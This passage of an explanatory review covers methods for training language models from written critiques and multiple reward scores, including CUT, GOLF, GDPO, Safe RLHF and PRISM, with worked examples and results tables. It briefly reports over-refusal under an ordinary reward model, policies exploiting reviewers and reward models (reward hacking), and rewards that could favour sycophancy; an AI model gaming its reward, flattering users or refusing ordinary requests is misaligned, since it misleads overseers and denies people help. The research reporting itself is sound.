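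The critic's ability mattered as well. GPT-4's critiques of the chat model's answers to 1,000 instructions raised the chat model's win rate by 8.7 points. The researchers then built a critic from the chat model by training it on 5,000 of GPT-4's critiques. This critic's critiques of answers to another 1,000 instructions raised the win rate by 4.2 points, while a critic trained on only 3,000 critiques had little effect.

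Xu and colleagues also compared learning from critiques with learning from scores, using GPT-4's critiques and scores of the same answers to 1,000 UltraFeedback instructions. CUT, which learned from the critiques, beat DPO, which learned from the scores, by 37.5 points on AlpacaEval with one starting model and 23.0 with another, though it did slightly worse on two multiple-choice tests. The researchers acknowledge that a fair comparison is hard. UltraFeedback's original critiques were mostly praise, which suited CUT badly, so the researchers had GPT-4 write new ones but kept the old scores. CUT also learns to imitate every word it doesn't flag, which DPO does not. Training a model only to imitate the answers would have shown how much this contributed.

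Preference pairs can also locate faulty words without critiques. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to turn rejected answers into chosen ones. The reward model then corrects a policy's answer and compares the two versions, giving +1 to words before the first difference and −1 to words that depart from the correction. On safety questions, training a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary reward model made it refuse too much, and its helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With a score for each word, it fell only to −4.03, and the model's answers were also safer. Adding the word scores into one total per answer gave −8.22, so scoring particular words accounted for much of the benefit. These results weaken the argument that developers need critiques to find where an answer went wrong.

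### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback in the prompt. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. During training, the model sees a question together with the feedback that an answer received, and learns to write that answer. It should end up following this rule:

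π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

The probability of writing answer o to question x, given feedback c, is proportional to the probability that the original model writes o, multiplied by the probability that o receives that feedback. The earlier policy writes the correct answer A 20% of the time and the false answers B and C 50% and 30% of the time. If reviewers write "correct year" about A 90% of the time and about each of B and C 5% of the time, then putting "correct year" in the prompt raises the probability of A to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.025 + 0.015), or 82%.

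Bad answers are useful because each one teaches the model what a criticism refers to. The researchers also hope that models can combine feedback they have only seen separately. A model that has seen "right year but dull" and "friendly but wrong year" might respond well to "right year and friendly", just as an image generator can draw a banana surfing without having seen a picture of one. In a second stage, the model writes answers with praise in the prompt, a reviewer comments on what it wrote, and the model trains on those comments.

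The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO reached 38.4% using scores from the same reviewer, so the small difference cannot be due to a stronger critic. Written feedback worked about as well as scores for mathematics, where a solution is mostly right or wrong. Late in training, GRPO earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the reviewer and the feedback-conditional policy had not.

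The model learned what the feedback meant. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with severe criticism, while an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model scored about the same with either prompt. The method still used numbers, despite the paper's title. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to identify which feedback was praise, and chose one correct and one incorrect answer per question for the first stage.

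### Learning from revisions when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the attempts at it get the same score. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to help the model learn from such questions. Its method, GOLF, puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for a new group of answers. If one succeeds, it replaces a failed attempt in the original group.

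Suppose all eight answers to the Eiffel Tower question score 0, and a revised answer that scores 1 replaces one of them, raising the mean to 0.125. GOLF does not divide by the standard deviation, so the revised answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. The update makes the model more likely to give the revised answer to the original question, with no critique in the prompt. GOLF also trains the model to write better revisions. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) does this too, applying a similar method to models that imitate human behaviour.

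Huang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on open-ended requests. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, judged the answers and wrote the critiques. The table averages six scores from five tests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Verdicts only | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Scores based on rubrics | 40.11 | 67.08 |
| Verdicts and single-answer critiques | 40.92 | 66.96 |
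| GOLF | 50.19 | 69.26 |

The verdict-only version also needed about 2.2 times as many training steps as GOLF to reach the same performance on three of the tests. But each GOLF step generates a second group of answers, so the saving in computation is probably smaller. Nearly half of GOLF's nine-point lead with Llama comes from one of the six scores.

The fourth row shows the method from *Critique-GRPO*, in which the model uses critiques to revise one answer at a time. It gained a point with Llama and nothing with Qwen, so GOLF's extra gain must come from combining critiques with several failed attempts, from choosing when to use the revisions, or from practice at revising. Removing critiques from GOLF still lowered its performance on open-ended tasks by 18.9%, while removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, removing critiques lowered performance by 4.9% and removing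 the other attempts lowered it by 6.6%.

The source of the benefit seems to vary by task. For open-ended requests, a much larger model gave the policy written advice, which could include information the policy lacked. For mathematics, the critiques drew on the true answer, which GRPO used only to score attempts, so the policy was learning partly from the correction. Programming gives the clearest evidence that identifying the fault helps, because the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, with no stronger model involved. GOLF solved 47.7% of the programming problems, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. But the model was also given several failed attempts at once, which may explain part of this difference.

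Chen and colleagues use similar revisions for shopping recommendations, with a simulated customer writing the feedback. Recommendations improved on three sets of Amazon reviews. However, the simulated customer works from other people's reviews of each product, which the recommender isn't given, so the feedback adds facts about the products as well as reasons for rejecting them.

### Teaching the reward model instead

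Critiques can also improve the reward model, while the policy still learns from a number. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied this for work that few people can judge well. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using another copy of it as the reward model and Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in for a scarce human expert. Every few hundred steps, they collected new critiques from Claude Opus 4.1 and trained the reward model on them.

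Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 or more expert judgements, and the improvement it produced was the benchmark for the other methods. Training against the reward model with no expert feedback achieved 8% of that improvement. Training the reward model on critiques and scores achieved all of it with a third as many expert judgements, or about 80% with up to 20 times fewer. Adding guidance to the reward model's prompt achieved up to 35% with 50 times fewer.

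They also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as in their most successful run. In every round, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps. Training the reward model on the critiques without the scores worked as well as training it on both. A stronger critic can't explain the gap, because the same expert supplied everything. Nor can direct training on critiques or repairs, because the policy never saw either. This is some of the best evidence that reasons contain useful information that scores lack.

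Part of the result could also come from a difference in how the two reward models score. The one trained on critiques writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the score-only version gives a number immediately. Comparing two reward models that both reason, with only one trained on the expert's reasons, would help separate these effects. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that the training would matter, since reward models that had learned only from verdicts tended to write superficial, repetitive critiques, and training on human critiques made the models' critiques more specific. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was an AI, which may be easier to learn from than a person.

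Writing justifications lowered the RewardBench score in Wang and colleagues' test, but reasons may help a reward model resist exploitation more than they help it rank ordinary answers.

### Revising the output and leaving the model alone

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses written feedback to improve a piece of text without any training. A language model proposes the text, which could be a prompt, a drawing written as code or the formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares it with the best version so far, picks the better one and explains why. The model then reads all the explanations so far and proposes another version.

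The name comes from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, with explanations taking the place of the gradient. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, searching with explanations that point in roughly the right direction can be exponentially faster than searching with scores or preferences. Suppose a text has 20 features, each either right or wrong. If an evaluator lists the wrong ones, the model can fix them all on its second attempt. If the evaluator only accepts or rejects the whole text, the model could have to try about a million combinations. But if the evaluator reliably says which of two versions is better, about 20 comparisons are enough, as long as the features don't interact and the model changes one at a time. The advantage of explanations therefore depends heavily on the kind of verdict they replace.

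In the main experiment, the model designed molecules to bind to six proteins. A docking program estimated how strongly each molecule would bind, and the score also rewarded molecules that resembled usable drugs. The feedback listed chemical properties, docking results and comparisons with known compounds. Feedback Descent's best molecules scored 9.91 on average, slightly above the best in a database of 260,155 compounds. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning system for designing molecules, averaged 8.90. According to Stanford AI Lab, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking runs than REINVENT on average.

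Feedback Descent has several advantages in that comparison, since it uses a language model with some knowledge of chemistry and feedback that draws on databases of known compounds. The researchers' controls are more informative.

| Feedback to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explanations of each comparison | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Explanations that belong to other molecules | 7.81 |

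All four versions use the same kind of model, so the extra 1.74 points must come from the feedback. The results with shuffled explanations also show that the explanation had to match the molecule, so general chemical advice wasn't enough. Nearly half of the average gain comes from one protein, but true explanations beat bare verdicts on all six. The results vary a lot by chance, though. On two of three proteins, shuffling half the explanations gave a better score than shuffling a quarter of them. The true feedback also compared molecules with known compounds that bind well, so besides giving reasons, it partly showed the model what a repair would look like.

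The method improves one text at a time without changing the model, so feedback on one task doesn't carry over to the next unless someone supplies it again. Ye and Benton's different method of using feedback to revise prompts produced no improvement in story writing and a quarter of the possible improvement in planning research. For broad skills like these, changing the model seems to work better than changing its instructions.

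### When models misuse correct feedback

An accurate critique helps a model only if the model acts on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question in a set. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the right answer and sometimes a full solution. Software hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it.

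When given explanations of its mistakes, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the explanations could include intermediate steps from the solution, so they often showed the model much of how to fix its answer as well as what was wrong with it.

All five models still stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the feedback should have made possible. Another model classified the remaining errors of Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning. Failure to act on clear and correct feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the test. The 100% figures come from tests with few unsolved problems. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications.

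The multiple-choice results are especially odd. GPQA, a science test, has four options per question, so anyone who crossed off each wrong choice would find the right answer within four attempts. Maverick, told only whether each answer was right or wrong, reached only about 86% after ten. Models often returned to one or two options even after being told they were wrong. The researchers found no link between this repetition and the models' confidence, the length of the reasoning or how well known the subject was. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

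These models date from 2024 and 2025, and training can improve how well a model uses feedback. In Huang and colleagues' work, a Llama model trained with GOLF passed 57.1% of tasks when it revised its answers using a checklist, compared with 42.8% after GRPO and 31.8% before either kind of training. Ordinary training on scores, such as GRPO, doesn't reliably teach this skill. On legal questions, GRPO made the model slightly worse at using the checklist than it was before training.

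Models can also apply feedback too widely. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model that learns from this may also drop emojis from messages to friends. With the methods it compared, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour changed elsewhere. Similarly, when the praise in the feedback-conditional policy's prompts included "concise", its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

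A critique can describe exactly what was wrong with one answer without specifying which other answers it applies to, so the identification problem arises again. To address this, Stephan and colleagues had GPT-4 invent requests to which the feedback applied, and similar-looking ones to which it didn't. For example, if the feedback was to answer Python questions with code and no explanation, a similar-looking request was "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" They trained the model to prefer revised answers to the relevant requests and to keep its original answers to the rest, including a set of unrelated ones. The examples that taught the model when not to apply the feedback contained no reasons, only requests and its original answers. This training reduced unwanted changes by 30%, and the model still followed the feedback about as well as one with the instruction in its prompt.

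## Whether the reasons survive when scores are combined

Critiques can be used to train a policy without being turned into a number, but separate scores usually have to be combined into one first. Most systems that score each fault add up the scores before updating the policy, so the update uses only the total.

Suppose an answer y has K criterion scores, R_1 to R_K, with fixed weights w_1 to w_K. A developer could calculate a separate update from each score and then add the updates together:

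Σ_k w_k · R_k · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) = (Σ_k w_k · R_k) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The gradient depends on the answer and the policy but not on the score, so it factors out of the sum. The K updates on the left therefore add up to the single update on the right, which uses only the total. This holds for every answer, so it also holds for the average over all the answers the policy might write. The policy gradient is therefore linear in the reward. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows for GRPO that subtracting each score's group average and then adding the results is the same as subtracting the group's average total from the total.

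Suppose a rude truth scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for tact, and a polite falsehood scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, both answers total 1 and get the same multiplier. Training then proceeds exactly as if a rater had given each answer a single score of 1. The policy might still learn from many totals that falsehood and rudeness are separate faults, but the developer's separate scores don't help it do so once they have been added together.

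Separate scores can therefore help only if something else about the training changes:

- The total can be more accurate, because people and models often judge narrow questions better than broad ones.
- Each score can apply only to the sentence or words it concerns, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so that different parts of an answer get different totals.
- The training software can rescale each score before adding it.
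- A non-linear rule, such as taking the lowest score, can replace the sum.
- The weights can change during training or afterwards.

### Rescaling each score first

With several scores, GRPO normally adds them up and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reverse the order. Their method subtracts the mean from each score, divides by that score's own standard deviation, and only then adds:

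A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_ik − mean of score k) / (standard deviation of score k)

A last step rescales the results across the whole training batch, which keeps them from growing as the developer adds more scores.

The table shows the advantages for two outputs with two yes/no scores, before that last step. They are ±0.71 rather than ±1, as in the earlier two-answer example, because the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger.

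| Output 1 | Output 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both | Passes one | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Fails both | Passes both | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Passes only the first | Passes only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO treats the first two rows identically, while GDPO gives a stronger training signal when the better output passes both tests. But the stronger signal reflects only how much better that output was. In the last row, where one output might be true but rude and the other polite but false, GDPO provides as little signal as GRPO does.

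Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO does better with three outputs. Suppose the outputs get (1, 1, 0) on the first score and (0, 0, 1) on the second. The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero, whereas Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages. GDPO's rescaled scores are non-zero, at (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every output. The same happens whenever there are two equally weighted scores and all the totals are equal, because one score falls by exactly as much as the other rises, so both have the same standard deviation.

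With three scores, the claim can hold. Suppose two outputs pass only the first test, one passes only the second and one passes only the third. GRPO again gives all four outputs zero, but GDPO gives −0.13 to the two that passed the first test and +0.13 to the others. The others get the higher value because fewer outputs passed the second and third tests.

In effect, GDPO divides each score's weight by how much that score varies within the group. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out that adding the scores before normalizing them reduces the influence of the less variable score by the ratio of the standard deviations. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, if the other outputs in the group are held fixed, an output's advantage depends only on its total score under GRPO but not under GDPO. But GDPO still produces one number per output. Within any group, that number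 is a weighted total of the scores, and the weights differ from one question to the next.

Those weights may not be the ones a developer wants. Suppose one of 16 answers has a formatting error and eight contain a falsehood. If the developer considers the two faults equally bad, GRPO penalises them equally, but GDPO penalises the formatting error by 3.75 and each falsehood by 0.97, because the formatting error is rarer.

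Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics with one score for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over-long before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
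| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO's accuracy is 6.3 points higher than GRPO's with the smallest model and 2.3 points higher with Qwen. AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem. Neither method made any of the models more accurate on AIME than before training. Both made answers much shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy in doing so. On some of the other mathematics tests, GRPO was ahead by up to a point with the two larger models. The results for calling software tools are steadier because they average five runs. On that task, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% with one model and from 39.2% to 40.9% with another.

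Some of this gain may come from the size of the updates rather than from treating the scores separately. In coding tests by Hu and colleagues, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other with the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead with the largest. Their own method beat GDPO at all four sizes, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, even though it can't distinguish between two outputs with equal totals. It keeps the ordinary total and changes only the divisor, which it calculates using the correlations between the scores.

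### Putting each score on its own words

Two reasons can remain distinct after their scores are added if they apply to different words. Suppose half of an answer is a friendly greeting and the other half gives a false date, and the answer's advantages are +1 for tone and −1 for accuracy. If both advantages are spread evenly over the answer, they cancel and the policy learns nothing. If each half instead gets 1.8 times the advantage that concerns it and 0.2 times the other, the greeting gets +1.6 and the date gets −1.6.

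*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. For each score, the policy processes its own answer twice, once with a prompt that includes the information behind every score, such as an error message or the correct answer, and once with that score's information left out. The words whose predicted probabilities change most get the largest share of that score's advantage. In one example, a database query is well formed but uses "at least 30" instead of "more than 30". The policy gets credit for the format, and the penalty falls mostly on the faulty comparison. CUT finds faulty words in a similar way, by comparing predictions after a critique and after praise.

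On database queries, this method beat GDPO by an average of 1.3 points with one model and 1.6 with another. On following detailed instructions, it led by 1.2 and 0.7 points, and the smaller gap is about the size of the variation between training runs. The gains are modest, but both methods rescaled the scores separately, so the results support placing each score on the relevant words. The method needs the information behind each score to be written out, which a rating alone doesn't provide.

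### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum can also overlook a good compromise entirely, as Vamplew and colleagues objected. Whether it does depends on the alternatives. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a risky chemistry question in three ways, or choose between two of them at random:

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety | Lower score on a typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
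| Always give full details | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Always give a partial answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between full details and refusal | 5 | 5 | 1 |

No choice of weights selects the partial answer, as in the earlier example of accuracy and tact, though equal weights would select it if it scored 6 on both helpfulness and safety. A weighted sum can find only policies that are best for some choice of weights, a set that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the convex hull. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, these policies lie on the outer edge, and the partial answer lies below the line joining the other two answers.

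A developer who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer the partial answer, because the coin toss has a higher average on both scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that such random mixtures can fill the gaps between fixed policies. But each user gets only one answer, and with the coin toss that answer is always either dangerous or useless. A developer who cares about individual answers could reward each answer by the lower of its two scores, which selects the partial answer. Using the lower of the two averages would select the coin toss. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a linear rule gives the same result whether it is applied to individual outcomes or to averages, but with a non-linear rule the two approaches can produce very different policies.

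The lower of an answer's scores is a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it as a reward. Rules about average scores are harder to express as a single reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that one reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes maximising the lowest average, counting how many averages pass a threshold, and maximising one average while keeping another above a limit. The condition is demanding because the reward must rank every policy correctly, not just the best one. They defend this requirement because training in complex environments often can't find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

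Liu and colleagues used a threshold on individual answers to keep a model from learning an easy goal at the expense of a hard one. In their mathematics experiment, the smallest model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were too long. The researchers then gave the point for length only to correct answers.

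| Answer | Ordinary total | Total with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary total gives a correct long answer the same score as a wrong short one, and the threshold breaks the tie. With GDPO, adding the threshold raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting point of 55.4%, but the share of over-long answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long.

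This rule deliberately ignores faults in length when an answer is wrong, and gives every wrong answer zero. Ye and colleagues use a similar rule for image captions, counting the score for good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's. Separate scores make such rules easy to write and revise, but a rater could assign the same totals directly.

### Weights that change during training

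A developer may know how much harm is tolerable without knowing what weight to put on it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) addresses this with two models trained on separate human judgements, one that scores helpfulness (R) and one that scores harm (C). The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity that training maximises as

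average of [R − λ · (C − d)]

where λ is the weight on harm. Training raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. Suppose the limit is 0, a harmful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and a refusal scores 0 and −1. When λ is 0.5, the harmful answer gets 1.5 and the refusal 0.5, so the policy shifts towards harmful answers. If average harm then exceeds the limit, λ rises. Once it reaches 2, the harmful answer gets 0 and the refusal gets 2.

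At each moment, the policy is still learning from a weighted sum. Keeping the harm score separate lets the software track it and find a suitable weight, which the developer would otherwise have to guess. A standard result in optimisation is that, if training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy within the limit is also the best policy for one fixed reward, R − λC, with the right λ. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof, because that reward would not rank all the other policies as the limit does.

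A limit on average harm also allows rare disasters. One answer with a harm score of 99 and 99 answers with scores of −1 average zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit, and proposes a version whose model should stay within it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of their average.

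Weights can also depend on how much is left to learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the score's current average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength of the effect. If formatting averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, a γ of 1 gives them factors of 0.05 and 0.6, so correctness counts 12 times as much as formatting if their weights started equal. In mathematics, this gave higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run. Nothing in the method prevents the policy from getting worse at a skill whose weight has shrunk.

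*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on one category at a time, such as accuracy, completeness or communication, instead of adding scores across categories. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by experts, this method beat a fixed weighted average by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, across four model sizes and averaged over five runs. The researchers point out that averaging shrinks the differences between answers' scores, which could weaken the training signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should undo most of the shrinkage. Alternating between categories also changes how much each one counts, which may explain part of the gain. The order of the categories affected the results too, so developers who use this method still have to choose a schedule, even if they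 no longer choose weights.

### A policy for each score

Changing the weights normally means training again. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* proposes a method, PRISM, that avoids this. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train one policy for each score and combine the policies when the model writes an answer. The policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix added to the prompt. There is also a negative policy, trained to produce answers that fail on at least one score. At each word, the software adds up the preferences of the positive policies, using adjustable weights, and subtracts those of the negative one:

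π*(y | x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y | x)^α_k / π⁻(y | x)^γ

Here π_k is the policy for score k, α_k is its weight, π⁻ is the negative policy and γ is the negative policy's weight.

This design keeps the reasons for approval separate but pools the reasons for rejection. Liang and colleagues argue that bad behaviour "need not be attributed to individual rewards", so a false answer and an offensive one both train the same negative policy. Their derivation also shows that, if every policy were trained perfectly, combining them would give the policy that maximises a single combined score, minus the usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy. With fixed weights, the benefit must therefore come from easier training. A more distinctive advantage is that a developer can adjust the weights after training. In a test on tool use, increasing the weight on correctness, format or length moved the corresponding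 measure in the intended direction.

PRISM had the highest overall score on two science tests with all three models tested. Its lead over the best alternative was 17.8 points with the first model and 0.6 with the third. The reported lead with the second was 8.0 points, but averaging that model's individual results the same way as the others gives only 2.6. Much of the largest lead came from following the required format. On the harder science test, PRISM produced the right format 81.3% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the next best method, but their accuracy was closer, at 33.0% and 30.8%. On tool use, PRISM and GDPO were nearly tied on one measure of accuracy (36.2% and 36.4%), and PRISM led by 1.3 points on another.

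The researchers also trained a version with one shared positive policy instead of separate ones. Its accuracy on those two measures was 1.8 and 0.9 points lower, which is the most direct evidence that separate policies help. However, the memory and computation needed to run them grow with the number of policies.

### How much the combining rule matters

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) is older but has the widest comparison of rules for combining scores. Williams had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers on one principle at a time, such as factuality, toxicity or sycophancy. He trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, combined their scores into one reward, and used PPO to train small models, from versions of GPT-2 up to a 7-billion-parameter Llama. He compared this method with using a single preference model trained on GPT-3.5's judgements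 under more general principles.

The separate preference models predicted human choices more accurately, and crowd workers preferred the resulting Llama model by a large margin. A set of separate models based on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single preference model based on Llama, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a product. These rules can give very different results for an answer with one serious fault. An answer that scores 1 on 11 principles and 0 on another has a median of 1 and a product of 0. Yet the six rules that Williams tested on predicting human choices did about equally well, and when GPT-4 compared GPT-2 models trained with different rules, the differences were indistinguishable from noise. Liang and colleagues also got almost identical results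 for helpfulness and safety whether they added the scores, multiplied them or used GDPO.

Since even the weighted sum beat the single preference model, most of the benefit must have come before the scores were combined. GPT-3.5 probably judged narrow questions more reliably than broad ones, which made the total a better reward. This fits the linearity result and is a reason to collect separate judgements even if the policy is trained only on their sum. It is weaker evidence that the combining rule never matters, because average win rates are a poor guide to rare answers with one terrible fault, for which a minimum or a threshold would matter most. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the rule also matters when one goal is much easier than another. The advantage of separate preference models also shrank as the models grew, and Williams expected it might be smaller still for the most capable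 ones.

Separate scores also had a benefit that didn't depend on the policy. When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A single preference model trained on the same choices could have learned to reward flattery without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer could see the problem and set that weight to zero or above, though the combined score would then predict the human choices slightly less well.

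## Whether knowing the reason changes what a model learns

Even if the reason for a rejection reaches the model, it might only reduce the number of examples the model needs, so that it ends up behaving like one trained on more verdicts. Or the reason might change how the model generalizes to cases unlike its training data. One way to tell is to give a model trained only on verdicts more data of the same kind. If it then behaves like the model that got reasons, the reasons only made learning faster. If a difference remains because the data fit several rules equally well, the reasons helped decide which rule the model learned.

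Most experiments on this question supply reasons through documents, example answers or prompts rather than through feedback on rejected outputs. They therefore address the more basic question of whether models can learn from reasons at all, not whether critiques work better than scores.

### The same examples with different reasons

The most controlled evidence concerns model specs, documents in which developers state how their models should behave, sometimes with reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) added a training stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss its spec.

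In the researchers' simplest experiment, the example conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of the taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on identical cheese conversations. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

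Every cheese conversation fits both values, so this is the identification problem again, and a stated reason seems to have solved it here. Documents that praise affordability might make a model favour cheap things even without the cheese conversations, but Li and colleagues found that the documents alone had a weaker effect than the two together. This suggests that the model did connect them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured this connection directly:

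interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly the trained model favours the value in question. Suppose a model chooses the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with cheese only and 60% with documents only. If it chooses that option 62% of the time with both, the interaction is zero, because the two effects just add together. If it chooses it 75% of the time, the interaction is 13 points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the cheese.

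Of the 12 results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been chance. Llama had an interaction of 16 points for pro-American values and no detectable one for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had 20 points for affordability and almost none for pro-American values. The researchers trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring. Still, the effect seems real in some models but too unreliable for a developer to count on.

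### When a few examples contradict the reason

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test of the same idea. In an invented world, an AI clerk decides which crew gets each trading run. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to crews that have had less work. Others read about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the crew with priority under the charter was also the cheapest.

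When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, a 110-billion-parameter model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training decisions (2%) with ones that went against the documents. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

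The researchers take this as a sign that the documents' effect is brittle, but the models may have drawn a sensible conclusion. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 decisions in the altered data, while "follow the charter" fits all but 164 (2%). The documents had led the models to favor the charter when both rules fit the data equally well, but the 164 decisions fit only the cheapest-crew rule. This is still a serious weakness in practice, because a developer's training data will usually contain some mistakes, and a stated reason won't protect a model from them if 2% of the examples can override it.

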